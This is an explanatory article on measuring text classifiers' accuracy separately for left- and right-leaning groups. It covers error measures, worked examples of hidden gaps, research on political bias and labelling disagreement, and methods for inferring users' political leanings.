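# Classifier accuracy by political group: how an overall score can hide unequal performance

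## What accuracy by political group means

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into fixed categories. Social media companies use classifiers to find posts that may break their rules. Political scientists use them to study more text than a team could label by hand. For example, Fulay and Roy (2023), in *Outgroup Animosity Has Risen*, ran one on 67 million tweets and 30 million Reddit comments to measure how often people wrote with hostility about the other political side.

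Developers usually summarize a classifier's performance in one figure, most often accuracy, the share of texts it categorizes correctly. Group-disaggregated accuracy is the same figure calculated separately for each political group, such as posts by left-leaning users and posts by right-leaning users. It can be reported alongside the overall figure or instead of it. The accuracy gap is the difference between two groups' results, in accuracy or another named measure. A classifier can have high overall accuracy and still have a very large gap. It can also make quite different mistakes about the two groups even when there is no gap in accuracy.

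### A model that flags hateful posts

Suppose a company wants a model that flags hateful posts. The most common way to build one is supervised machine learning, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes in detail. The company collects posts and pays annotators to mark each one hateful or not hateful. These marked posts are the training set. A learning algorithm then adjusts numerical weights on features of the text (in simple models, individual words) so that the model's output matches the annotators' marks as closely as possible. To classify a new post, the model adds up the weighted features, converts the sum into a probability that the post is hateful, and flags the post if the probability is above a threshold, often 0.5. The company could also skip the training and prompt a large language model to label each post.

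Either way, finding out how good the result is requires a test set, a separate batch of posts that people have also marked but that the model did not see in training. The marks on the test set are the reference labels (Jurafsky and Martin call them gold labels), and a flag counts as right or wrong only by comparison with them. A reference label for hatefulness records what particular annotators thought of a post under particular instructions, so a model is scored as correct when it repeats their mistakes.

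### The measures and how to calculate them

Every measure used here comes from one small table, the confusion matrix, which crosses the model's output with the reference labels. In this invented test set there are 1,000 posts, of which 100 are hateful:

| | Label: hateful | Label: not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model flags the post** | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| **Model leaves it alone** | 20 | 820 | 840 |
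| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

| Measure | Definition | In this table |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of all posts that are hateful | 100 / 1,000 = 10% |
| Accuracy | share of all posts that the model gets right | (80 + 820) / 1,000 = 90% |
| False positive rate | share of non-hateful posts that the model flags | 80 / 900 = 8.9% |
| False negative rate | share of hateful posts that the model misses | 20 / 100 = 20% |
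| Precision | share of flagged posts that are hateful | 80 / 160 = 50% |
| Recall | share of hateful posts that the model flags | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | average of recall over both categories | (80% + 91.1%) / 2 = 85.6% |
| Macro F1 | average of the F1 score over both categories | (0.62 + 0.94) / 2 = 0.78 |

Recall is one minus the false negative rate. The 91.1% in the balanced accuracy row is recall for non-hateful posts, because the model correctly labels 820 of the 900.

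The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR / (P + R). It is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would be, so flagging everything does not produce a good F1. F1 is 0.62 for hateful posts and 0.94 for non-hateful posts, where precision is 820 out of 840. Macro F1 averages these two scores with equal weight, although one category is nine times as large as the other. The name "macro F1" is also used for a second formula. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, describes this version, which averages precision and recall over the categories first and then takes the harmonic mean. For the table above it gives 0.79 instead of 0.78, but the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5.

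A program can have high accuracy without finding any hateful posts. One that never flagged a post would also score 90% on this test set, since 900 of the 1,000 posts are not hateful. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a pie company that searches a million tweets for the 100 that mention its pies. A program that always answers "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but finds none of them.

The same thing happens less dramatically in real work. Fulay and Roy's classifier marks each post as negative, neutral or positive towards a named politician or party. Its accuracy was 81% on 4,399 labelled posts. But 3,315 of those were neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have reached 75%. Macro F1 was 0.69, and the classifier found 62% of the negative posts, which were the study's main focus.

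### Overall accuracy is a weighted average

Now divide the test set by politics. If n_L posts come from left-leaning users and n_R from right-leaning users, out of n in all, then

overall accuracy = (n_L / n) × accuracy on the left + (n_R / n) × accuracy on the right.

For any classifier, overall accuracy is the average of the groups' accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the posts. Suppose a model correctly classifies 92% of 8,000 left-leaning posts and 72% of 2,000 right-leaning posts. It gets 7,360 plus 1,440 posts right, or 8,800 out of 10,000, so its overall accuracy is 88%. That is only four points below its accuracy on left-leaning posts, even though it misclassifies 28% of right-leaning posts and 8% of left-leaning ones. When the larger of two groups has the higher accuracy, the overall figure falls below it by the gap between the groups multiplied by the smaller group's share,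 here 20 points times one fifth.

Readers cannot work out each group's accuracy from the overall 88%. With the same mix of posts, a model would also score 88% overall if it scored 88% on both groups, 98% on the left and 48% on the right, or 100% on the left and 40% on the right. The overall score also depends on how much of the test set comes from each group. The same model would score 82% on a test set with 5,000 posts from each side, and a reader might mistake it for a worse model. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) give an extreme case in which a model gets all 90 examples from one group right and all 10 from another wrong, for an overall accuracy of 90%.

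Some other measures also average the groups' figures, but with different weights. Overall recall weights each group by its number of hateful posts, overall false positive rate by its number of non-hateful posts, and overall precision by its number of flags. Balanced accuracy and macro F1 combine results for two categories, hateful and non-hateful, and the groups can have different weights in each. The overall figure can therefore fall outside the range of the two groups' own figures.

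The usual remedy is to split the test set by group and calculate every measure separately for each group, but this leaves a smaller sample behind each figure. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) points out that even a moderately large test set soon yields very small groups once researchers combine attributes such as party and age, and a figure from a small group needs a confidence interval before anyone relies on it.

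The practice spread in machine learning after audits in the late 2010s that concerned race and gender. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from six countries to test three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, but error rates ranged from 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a short document with every model, giving its results for each relevant group and for combinations of groups. Part of the precedent came from medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration has required clinical trial results by age, race and gender since 1998.

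### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

Splitting accuracy by group is not enough, because accuracy treats a wrongly flagged post and a missed hateful post as the same mistake. Suppose two groups have 1,000 posts each, with 100 hateful posts in each. Group A is the table given earlier, with 80 false flags and 20 misses. In group B the numbers are the other way round:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
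| False flags | 80 | 20 |
| Missed hateful posts | 20 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85.6% | 58.9% |
| Macro F1 | 0.78 | 0.62 |

The classifier is equally accurate for both groups, but it is four times as likely to flag a harmless post from group A as a harmless post from group B, and it misses most of the hateful posts from group B. This is differential error, meaning that the rate or direction of error depends on the group. Precision also happens to be equal. Half of the flagged posts in each group are hateful, so a moderator who checked them might see nothing wrong.

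The same model would cause a different problem for a researcher who counted flags to compare the groups. The model flags 160 posts from group A and 40 from group B, so the researcher would conclude that group A was four times as hateful, even though the two groups are equally hateful.

Balanced accuracy and macro F1 are both lower for group B, but users who write harmless posts are worse off in group A. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar point about surveillance, where the people who run a system may care most about a low false negative rate and the people under observation about a low false positive rate. They recommend publishing all the error rates and explaining which ones the developers prioritized. Calculating these rates does not settle whether a difference in either one is unfair.

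Work on hate speech and race shows why it helps to distinguish how often a classifier flags text from how often it does so wrongly. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and applied them to other tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. The classifiers predicted abuse in the African-American English tweets at substantially higher rates. This difference could in principle come from a difference in base rates, and showing a difference in false positive rates would require reference labels for those tweets. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, report a high false positive rate on African-American English text.

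The reverse of the invented example is possible as well: an accuracy gap with no differential error. Accuracy equals the base rate times recall, plus the share of non-hateful posts times one minus the false positive rate. So it moves whenever the base rate moves. Imagine a model that catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others, in both groups alike, where the groups differ only in how much hateful material they post:

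| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 89.0% |
| Macro F1 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Precision | 64% | 91% |
| Balanced accuracy | 87.5% | 87.5% |

The second group has lower accuracy than the first but higher macro F1, and the two groups have equal balanced accuracy. Opitz proves that balanced accuracy (which Opitz calls macro recall) stays the same when the base rate changes and the error rates are held fixed, unlike accuracy, precision and macro F1.

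*We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2024) found in simulations that macro F1 was also robust to the base rate. The simulated model either gave the right answer, with a fixed probability, or guessed in proportion to how common each category was. It therefore chose each category about as often as that category occurred, and when a model does this, macro F1 equals balanced accuracy. A real classifier with one threshold for everybody will often not meet this condition in both groups, so the finding may not apply to it.

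### Four meanings of "political group"

The groups so far have been users who write posts. Studies of political bias in classifiers often group texts by something other than who wrote them, and a phrase like "less accurate for conservatives" can refer to any of four groupings.

The author group is the political side of the person who wrote the text. It is the relevant grouping for checking whether a platform wrongly removes more posts from one side's users, or whether a researcher miscounts what one side's users write.

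The outlet is the publication in which a text appeared. Outlets are easier to sort than users because there are far fewer of them and they publish a lot. But newspaper articles are long and professionally written and edited, while a post may be short and sarcastic, so a model could handle articles from left-wing and right-wing newspapers equally well and still do badly on the slang of one side's users. The outlet also doesn't establish the politics of the person sharing an article, since people also link to articles to attack them.

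The target is the party, politician or group that a text is about. A model that misses more hateful posts about one side may also miss more of those written by the other side. Suppose a model catches 80% of hateful posts about the left but only 50% of those about the right, and each side's users write 100 hateful posts, 90 of them about the other side. The model then catches 77 of the hateful posts by right-leaning users and 53 of those by left-leaning users. If each side instead aimed half of its hateful posts at its own camp, the model would catch 65 from each side. The gap by target would still be 30 points, but the gap by author would be zero. Researchers therefore need to know who writes about whom to work out one gap from the other.

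Fulay and Roy broke down results for the same 4,399 posts by the political leaning of the author and of the target, a comparison few studies allow. Accuracy was 82% for left-leaning authors and 80% for right-leaning ones, and 81% for posts about either side. When the model labelled a post negative, it was right 63% of the time for left-leaning authors and 62% for right-leaning ones, but 65% of the time for posts about the left and 60% for posts about the right. None of these gaps is large, but the largest appears only in the breakdown by target.

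Some test sets contain sentences about groups of people but none written by users. Mitchell and colleagues' example for text is a model card for Perspective API, a tool from the Google company Jigsaw that scores comments for toxicity. The tool was tested on artificial sentences made by inserting identity terms into templates, and its first version did poorly on several terms, including "gay" and "lesbian". The results are useful, but they cannot show how the tool treats comments by gay and lesbian users, because no user wrote the test sentences.

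The fourth grouping is by annotator, meaning the people who label the posts. Unlike the other three, it changes which answers count as correct and leaves the posts and the model's output the same. If a second panel of annotators with different politics considered 40 of the 80 false flags in the first table hateful, and agreed with the first panel on everything else, accuracy would rise from 90% to 94%, the false positive rate would fall from 8.9% to 4.7%, and the base rate would go from 10% to 14%. The model would not have improved. It would agree more with the second panel than with the first, which alone does not show whether it makes more mistakes on posts by left-leaning or right-leaning authors.

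The groupings can still affect one another. Xia and colleagues found that annotators' perceptions of toxicity in existing hate speech datasets correlated strongly with signs of African-American English. Models trained on those labels reproduced the pattern and tended to amplify it, so the annotators' judgements led to a higher false positive rate for a group of authors.

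## Four views of what an accuracy gap shows

Suppose an audit finds that a classifier is less accurate for posts by right-leaning authors than for posts by left-leaning ones. The classifier may be politically biased, in which case its developers should close the gap. But the two groups may post different things, so even a neutral classifier would be more accurate for one group than the other. The groups may also disagree about which posts are hateful, in which case the gap depends on who labelled the test set. Or the gap may be real but too small to affect what a researcher concludes from the classifier's output.

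Researchers have defended each of these views, and more than one can be true of the same classifier. Most of the arguments were originally about other subjects, such as job applications or suspended accounts, so they need some adapting to apply to accuracy by author group.

### A gap as political bias

Peters (2022), in *Algorithmic Political Bias in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, argues that algorithms can discriminate against people for their politics in much the same way as for their gender or race. By algorithmic political bias he means output that tends to violate a moral or social standard, and so unfairly favours or disadvantages people, groups or content because of their political orientation. The argument has four premises:

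1. Where politics should be irrelevant to a decision, it is unfair to treat people worse because of their politics.
2. Algorithms can learn to do this in the same ways that they learn gender and racial bias.
3. Social norms against political bias are weaker, so it gets into algorithms more easily and people are less likely to notice it.
4. Algorithms can work out the politics of people who would prefer to keep it private, so staying quiet no longer protects them.

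Peters concludes that political bias in algorithms is a substantial risk with its own difficulties. He does not claim that it is more common, harmful, or urgent than gender or racial bias.

Peters illustrates the first premise with an imaginary scholarship algorithm. Its training data show that liberal students have had lower achievement at a university because of structural disadvantages, so it prefers conservative applicants to liberal ones with identical grades. He considers this biased, even though the data are accurate and no human prejudice went into the training, because people would call the same treatment of female applicants unfair.

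In this example, bias arises because the algorithm copies an existing inequality. Bias can also come from mislabelled data, for instance if employers have marked down CVs that mention campaigning for the other party. Peters comes closest to describing an accuracy gap when he discusses the remaining source, unrepresentative data. He imagines an algorithm that sorts people into academics and non-academics. Fewer than 18% of US professors are Marxists, so the training data contain few examples of Marxist academics, and the algorithm is more likely to misclassify them. Peters says the difference in error between Marxists and others would indicate political bias.

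The argument's most distinctive premise is about norms. Peters cites an experiment in which Democrats and Republicans chose between two scholarship applicants. Most chose the applicant from their own party, even when the other had better grades, and party affected their decisions more than race did. In surveys, many academics openly said they would discriminate against colleagues with opposing politics. Peters thinks people learn to accept hostility towards opponents in campaigns and the media, then carry it into work such as hiring or labelling data. Labellers are less likely to check themselves for political bias, and colleagues may not object if the bias hurts their own opponents. The law is also less clear, since political belief is a protected characteristic in Germany and the EU but not in the UK or many US states.

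On concealment, Peters points to algorithms that infer people's politics from their Facebook likes. In one study, a facial recognition algorithm correctly told the liberal from the conservative in 72% of pairs of photographs, compared with 55% for humans and 50% for guessing.

One objection is that people choose their politics but not their gender or race. Peters answers that political orientation is partly biological and that gender and race are sometimes a matter of choice. Another objection is that an algorithm could pick up any irrelevant trait, such as hair colour. He replies that hair colour doesn't divide society in a comparable way, and that no part of public life tolerates hostility towards blondes. He is less confident about remedies. Politically diverse teams might catch more bias, but some people's convictions put them off working in AI. Stronger norms of civility could silence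 marginalized groups.

Franke (2022), in *Algorithmic Political Bias—an Entrenchment Concern*, accepts Peters's case and adds another risk. A biased algorithm classifies people as liberals or conservatives, and people often conform to the way they are classified, so the bias could entrench political positions. Peters (2022), in *Algorithmic Political Bias Can Reduce Political Polarization*, offers a new example of people conforming, but argues that the bias can also have the opposite effect. The exchange is about the consequences of political bias, and neither writer disputes that algorithms can acquire it.

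Peters's evidence is weak for this topic because it is about prejudice in people, while his biased algorithms are mostly hypothetical. He also sets aside platforms that filter content under a policy, because it is hard to tell which of those cases are unfair. Closing an accuracy gap would not be enough to meet his standard. He would still call the scholarship algorithm biased even if it predicted achievement equally well for liberals and conservatives.

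### Unequal behaviour, unequal results

A group's results also depend on what its members do. Mosleh (2024), in *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, describes research with David Rand and others on why Twitter suspended more conservative than liberal accounts. The researchers found that accounts that had shared pro-Trump hashtags also linked to more low-quality news. A platform that applies the same rule to everyone will sanction one side more if that side shares more misinformation, so unequal sanctions alone cannot show whether its policy is biased. Rand says the basic point would be the same if liberals had shared more low-quality news.

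A measured difference in behaviour can depend on who decides what counts as misinformation. If fact-checkers lean left, their bias could create an apparent difference. Mosleh and his co-authors therefore also used ratings of news sites from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, and the difference remained. According to MIT Sloan, it remained even when only Republicans did the rating.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, used Community Notes to test the charge of biased raters in another way. In this system, X users propose notes on posts they consider misleading, and other users vote on whether the notes are helpful. A note counts as helpful only if people who usually disagree with each other approve of it, which removes many purely partisan complaints. For example, users proposed 1,011 notes on Joe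 Biden's posts, but only 13 reached helpful status.

The study grouped posts by author and inferred each author's party mainly from the accounts they followed. Republicans wrote 60% of the posts with proposed notes and 70% of the posts with notes rated helpful, which was 2.3 times as many of the latter as Democrats wrote. Democrats wrote more of the posts in a random sample from X, so the imbalance was not simply due to Republicans posting more. If Democratic raters had caused the imbalance, the requirement for agreement among raters should have made it smaller among posts with helpful notes, but it was larger. This is good evidence that rater bias is not the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence about misinformation in general, because the data on notes cover only posts that someone chose to write a note about.

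*Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) found a similar pattern across seven social media platforms, with users sharing more lower-quality news on the right-leaning ones. The study compared platforms, so it does not establish what each side's users do on any one platform.

This research is about how much each side shares or how often it is sanctioned, not how often a classifier is wrong. But the same reasoning applies to accuracy, which changes with the base rate, and can apply to false positive rates too. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 30% of harmless posts that are close to breaking the rules and 2% of other harmless posts, whoever wrote them. If 10% of one side's harmless posts are close to breaking the rules, and 30% of the other side's are, the false positive rates will be 4.8% and 10.4%. The second side's rate is more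 than twice the first's, although the classifier treats similar posts alike.

None of this shows that a particular classifier is neutral. Right-leaning users could share more misinformation and also have more of their accurate posts wrongly flagged. Mosleh likewise says that the analysis of enforcement does not rule out bias by the platforms. To test a classifier for bias, an auditor would have to compare similar posts from the two sides, using labels that both sides could accept.

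### No single accuracy to equalize

Such labels may not exist. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) observe that people disagree about what is toxic or misleading, and that much of this disagreement would remain however carefully they read the instructions. Developers usually settle these disagreements by majority vote, which makes the largest group's opinion the reference label. Gordon and colleagues ask who should help decide whether a comment is removed. They contrast this with research on fair outcomes, which might examine whether a platform removes two groups' comments equally often.

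A classifier's measured accuracy can fall sharply when minority opinions count. Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021), an article on earlier work by Gordon and others, reports that toxicity classifiers scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After the researchers filtered out annotators' inconsistencies and accounted for the remaining disagreement, the score was at most 0.73.

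Gordon and colleagues propose making the choice of annotators explicit. Their jury learning system predicts how each annotator in the training data would label a new post. The operator chooses the makeup of a jury, such as six men and six women, and the system repeatedly draws matching annotators and combines their predicted labels. When 18 online moderators chose their own juries, 14% of classifications changed. Operators could select jurors by political affiliation if the dataset recorded it, but the changes in jury membership that Gordon and colleagues highlight concern race and gender.

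An invented example shows how political disagreement could affect an accuracy gap. Left-leaning and right-leaning authors each write 1,000 posts. A left-leaning and a right-leaning panel of annotators agree on 900 posts from each side, and the classifier gets 810 of each 900 right. The other 100 posts from each side attack the opposing camp, and only the attacked camp's panel considers them hateful. The classifier flags all of them as hateful.

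| Whose labels | Accuracy for left-leaning authors | Accuracy for right-leaning authors |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning annotators | 81% | 91% |
| Right-leaning annotators | 91% | 81% |

Each panel would conclude that the classifier is 10 points less accurate for its own side. Better measurement would not settle which panel is right.

This argument has a limit, however. Changing the panel can alter each group's accuracy by at most the share of its posts in dispute, here 10 points, so it can change the gap by at most 20 points. If the gap were 25 points, the same group would have the higher accuracy whichever panel supplied the labels. The groups can also have equal accuracy despite the disagreement. If the classifier flagged only half of the disputed posts from each side, both groups would have 86% accuracy by either panel's labels, though the panels would still disagree about which posts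 it got wrong.

A platform could try to avoid the problem by giving annotators a more precise definition of hate speech. According to Stanford HAI, Gordon objects that annotators then suppress their real views to give the "right" answer. That matters more if the platform wants to represent public opinion than if it wants to know whether a post breaks a written rule, although people would still have to write the rule.

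### A small gap that leaves the conclusions intact

Social scientists use classifiers as measuring instruments, so they need to know whether an accuracy gap could have produced their findings. Fulay and Roy accepted their classifier's slightly higher accuracy for left-leaning authors because their main results stayed the same when they changed the model or the list of political keywords used to select posts.

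On this view, all classifiers make mistakes, but a study of millions of posts draws conclusions from averages and trends. If one model's mistakes caused a trend, a model with different mistakes should produce a different one. Fulay and Roy trained two other models, which differed in how often they labeled posts negative, and reached the same main findings with each. They also repeated the analysis five times with a random tenth of the keywords removed.

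This is more reassuring for large findings than for small ones. The classifier labelled about 30% of right-leaning politicians' tweets about the left as negative in 2015, and over 60% in 2022. An accuracy gap of a few points could not explain that rise. But the study also scored hostility towards the other side among accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers, counting a negative post as 1, a neutral post as 0 and a positive post as −1. Left-leaning accounts averaged 0.44 and right-leaning ones 0.48. If 30% of each side's posts were actually negative and the rest neutral, and the classifier had the same recall for both sides, a false positive rate four points higher for one side would raise its average by about 0.03, which is most of the 0.04 difference.

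Agreement between the three models is also less informative because they all learned from the same posts, labelled by the same three annotators. If the annotators had been quicker to see hostility in one side's posts, each model could have learned the same bias, and removing keywords would not have revealed it. Fulay and Roy acknowledge that their comparisons between groups depend on how they defined and labelled polarizing speech.

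Their defence is hard to apply to content moderation. A researcher can tolerate errors that leave a trend unchanged, but accurate averages across a platform don't help a user whose harmless post is removed.

### Where the views part

The gap may be hard to measure reliably. An auditor has to infer most users' politics from indirect evidence, such as the accounts they follow, and mistakes in doing so can hide a gap. A small sample can also produce one by chance. Without a reliable measurement, Peters could not show that there is a gap to call bias, and Fulay and Roy could not know that theirs was small.

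The training data may have caused the gap. If mislabelled or unrepresentative data caused it, as in two of the routes Peters describes, better data should shrink it. But some of the gap should remain if the two sides post different things, as Mosleh and Rand argue about misinformation. Researchers can test this by training the same classifier on data that favour different sides and comparing the results.

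The question of whose labels should count is partly factual, since researchers can check whether a gap persists when different annotators label the data. If the gap reverses, somebody has to choose which panel's labels to use. Renault and colleagues rely on agreement between people who usually disagree, while Gordon and colleagues want operators to choose a jury of annotators openly.

People who agree on all of this could still disagree about which errors matter morally. Peters objects when politics influences a decision it should play no part in, even if the prediction is accurate. Someone who cares most about wrongly removed posts would look at false positive rates, and might want them to be equal for both political groups even if the difference came entirely from what each group writes.

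## How users are sorted into left and right

To compare a classifier's accuracy for left-leaning and right-leaning authors, an auditor first has to sort the authors into those groups. Social media accounts rarely come with a party label, so researchers infer one from what users say about themselves, whom they follow, where they comment or how they write. All of these methods work best on people who are open about their politics. Putting users in the wrong group usually makes the measured accuracy gap smaller than the real one, but it can also make it larger.

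### Ways of assigning a leaning

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Survey users and ask for their account names | Expensive, and limited to people who agree to take part |
| Profile statements | Search profiles for phrases such as "proud Democrat" | Few people state their politics, and many who do are activists |
| Voter files | Match accounts to US records of party registration | Misses people who use pseudonyms or have not registered with a party |
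| Accounts followed | Compare which politicians each user follows | Some people follow politicians they oppose |
| Communities joined | Check which political forums a user comments in | Misses anyone who avoids such forums |
| Language model | Ask a model to read a user's posts and guess | Less reliable for people who seldom discuss politics |

Researchers usually check the other methods against self-reports, because self-reports don't require anyone to guess a user's politics. Self-report is also the easiest method to defend legally, since European law treats political opinions as sensitive data.

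The choice of method affects who ends up in the study. *Classification without (Proper) Representation* (Alkiek, Zhang and Jurgens, 2022) compared three ways of finding liberals and conservatives on Reddit: the political labels ("flair") that some users display beside their names, statements such as "I only vote Republican", and participation in partisan subreddits (Reddit's topic forums). Few users could be found by more than one method. Conservatives made up 74% of the users with flair, 65% of those found through subreddits and 41% of those who had stated their politics in a comment.

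Users found through partisan subreddits also wrote substantially more toxic replies than the other two groups, after accounting for where the conversation took place. An auditor testing a toxicity classifier would therefore get a different base rate of toxic replies depending on how they found users, which could change the measured accuracy.

Alkiek and colleagues found 5,524 users who declared opposing affiliations within 90 days. These users wrote an average of 266 comments a month, compared with 82 for other political users, so a few wrongly sorted accounts can produce many wrongly sorted posts. Another 2,076 users changed sides, apparently in good faith, at least a year after first declaring a side, so any label based on their older comments would be out of date.

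### Barberá's follow-network method

The political scientist Pablo Barberá and colleagues developed a widely used method based on the accounts people follow. It assumes that people mostly follow politicians they agree with. Fulay and Roy applied it to Twitter in five steps:

1. They listed the accounts of 1,361 US politicians, most of them members of Congress or candidates for it.
2. They collected all the followers of these accounts and kept the users who followed at least ten.
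3. They built a matrix with one row per user and one column per politician, entering 1 if the user followed the politician and 0 if not.
4. They reduced each user's row to a single score, so that users who followed similar politicians had similar scores.
5. They classified users with scores above 0 as left-leaning and users with scores below −1.2 as right-leaning, and dropped everyone in between.

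A tiny invented matrix shows how the fourth step works. The last column is the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that best separates the users:

| User | Politician A | Politician B | Politician C | Politician D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.60 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.97 |

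The calculation finds the main pattern in who follows whom. In the United States that pattern is largely partisan, so the calculation doesn't need party labels for A and B, who are Democrats, or C and D, who are Republicans. The direction of the scale is arbitrary, so Fulay and Roy flipped the signs where necessary to make higher scores mean further left.

For Reddit, they replaced politicians with 78 political subreddits. Each entry in the matrix was the logarithm of the number of positively rated comments a user had made in a given subreddit. On both platforms the scores formed two clusters, with more users on the left, and checks of some individual users suggested that the sorting made sense. For example, high scorers on Reddit commented mostly in r/politics and r/Liberal, and low scorers mostly in r/Conservative.

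Dropping the users between the cut-offs should remove many whom the method would have misclassified. The remaining users, about 1.1 million on Twitter, all followed at least ten politicians and had a fairly clear leaning, so the small accuracy gap that Fulay and Roy found between left-leaning and right-leaning authors may not hold for people who follow few or no politicians.

### Accuracy on ordinary users

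By the early 2010s, several research teams had reported that they could infer Twitter users' politics with over 90% accuracy. In *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, Cohen and Ruths (2013) suspected that these figures, including one from a paper Ruths had co-written, were too high, because the test users were mostly politicians and people who advertised their party.

The researchers assembled three sets of US users, with up to 1,000 recent tweets from each. The political figures were governors, senators and representatives. The active users named a party or ideology in their profiles, and the researchers checked the profiles by hand to exclude people who had written things like "Can't stand liberals!". The modest users had no such label but sometimes tweeted about politics.

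Finding the modest users took the most work. Cohen and Ruths started with 10,000 people and looked for tweets containing political hashtags that politicians from both parties used about equally. They avoided partisan hashtags, which would have selected the people who were easiest to classify. Five paid online workers then read up to ten of these tweets per user and labeled the user Republican, Democrat or unknown. A user entered the final set only if at least three workers agreed on a party.

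Cohen and Ruths trained and tested a separate classifier on each set, using a support vector machine, a standard method at the time. Its features included the words, hashtags and mentions that best distinguished the two parties. The last column, calculated from the size of each party's group, is the accuracy of a program that always guesses the larger party:

| Set | Users | Classifier's accuracy | Always guessing the larger party |
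|---|---|---|---|
| Political figures | 397 | 91% | 51% |
| Active | 1,837 | 84% | 53% |
| Modest | 262 | 68% | 60% |

The abstract gives the accuracy on modest users as "barely 65%". Either way, the classifier was only a little better than a program that labeled every user a Democrat. This seems to be mainly because modest Republicans and Democrats wrote about similar things. The topics associated with the two parties overlapped by 61% among modest users, compared with 37% among political figures.

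Accuracy for the general public may be even lower than 68%. Most of the original 10,000 users were left out of the final set because they didn't tweet about politics or the workers couldn't agree on their party. The reference labels are also uncertain, because they are strangers' judgments based on a few tweets.

Cohen and Ruths then tested each classifier on the other two sets. In this table the rows are most naturally read as the training set:

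| Trained on | Tested on figures | Tested on active | Tested on modest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | 91% | 72% | 66% |
| Active | 62% | 84% | 69% |
| Modest | 54% | 57% | 68% |

The paper's introduction gives a much more dramatic result: the classifier trained on politicians was only 11% accurate on modest users. A classifier with two options could score that low only if its clues pointed the wrong way. This might happen if, say, Republican politicians used a hashtag to promote a policy and ordinary Democrats used it to complain. But reversing the classifier's answers would then give 89% accuracy, far better than the classifier trained on modest users themselves. The results table has 66% for this test, or 54% if the columns are the training sets, and no figure below 50%. The 11% figure and the paper's statement that transferred classifiers did much worse than chance are therefore probably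 both mistakes.

The corrected result still supports the paper's main argument, because a classifier trained on politicians lost 25 points when applied to modest users. Later studies found similar problems. Alkiek and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A text model trained on Reddit users with flair scored 0.71 on other users with flair but 0.55 on users found through partisan subreddits. The best model of any kind scored 0.60 across all users.

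### Moderates

Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, had 3,938 US Twitter users place themselves on a seven-point scale from very conservative to very liberal in a survey, instead of having strangers guess their politics. For comparison, they selected 13,651 users who followed four prominent politicians from one side and none of the four chosen from the other.

The researchers trained models to tell conservatives from liberals at each distance from the centre. These are the AUC scores for models that used political terms, along with how often each group used political words:

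| Groups compared | AUC | Political words as a share of all words |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of one side's politicians | 0.97 | 2.6% to 3.0% |
| Very conservative and very liberal | 0.79 | 0.8% |
| Conservative and liberal | 0.68 | 0.5% to 0.6% |
| Moderately conservative and moderately liberal | 0.59 | 0.4% to 0.5% |

Even people who called themselves very liberal or very conservative were much harder to sort than the followers of politicians. For people just to either side of the centre, the model did little better than guessing. The best version placed users correctly on the full seven-point scale 27.6% of the time, compared with 19.6% for always choosing the most common answer.

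This is stronger evidence than Cohen and Ruths had, because the users supplied the labels. It also suggests that the difficulty lies partly in the posts. Users who hardly mention politics give any text-based method very little information.

### How well language models do

Large language models can sort clear political statements well. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) tested Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on two collections of statements. The model distinguished left from right with 98% accuracy in one and 84.5% in the other, which came from survey questions about the values of Harris and Trump supporters. Sorting people is harder, because most of what they post isn't a statement of political values.

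Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, asked two models whether users were Republicans or Democrats. The users were 3,511 people who had stated their party on the debating site Debate.org, and about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments were popular in r/Conservative or r/democrats. The models did not see comments from those two subreddits. Each model labelled each of a user's texts separately and rated its confidence in the label, and the researchers combined the labels into one verdict per user.

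The better model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had these macro F1 scores when the verdict relied on its most confident labels:

| | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Political texts | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Texts on other topics | 0.69 | 0.80 |

The two parties were almost equal in size, so guessing would score about 0.5. GPT-4o scored 0.65 and 0.62 on single texts, and higher when several were combined. On Debate.org, religion was nearly as revealing as politics, while sports, music and fashion were less so. The models were more confident about texts containing words such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift", which have become associated with one side.

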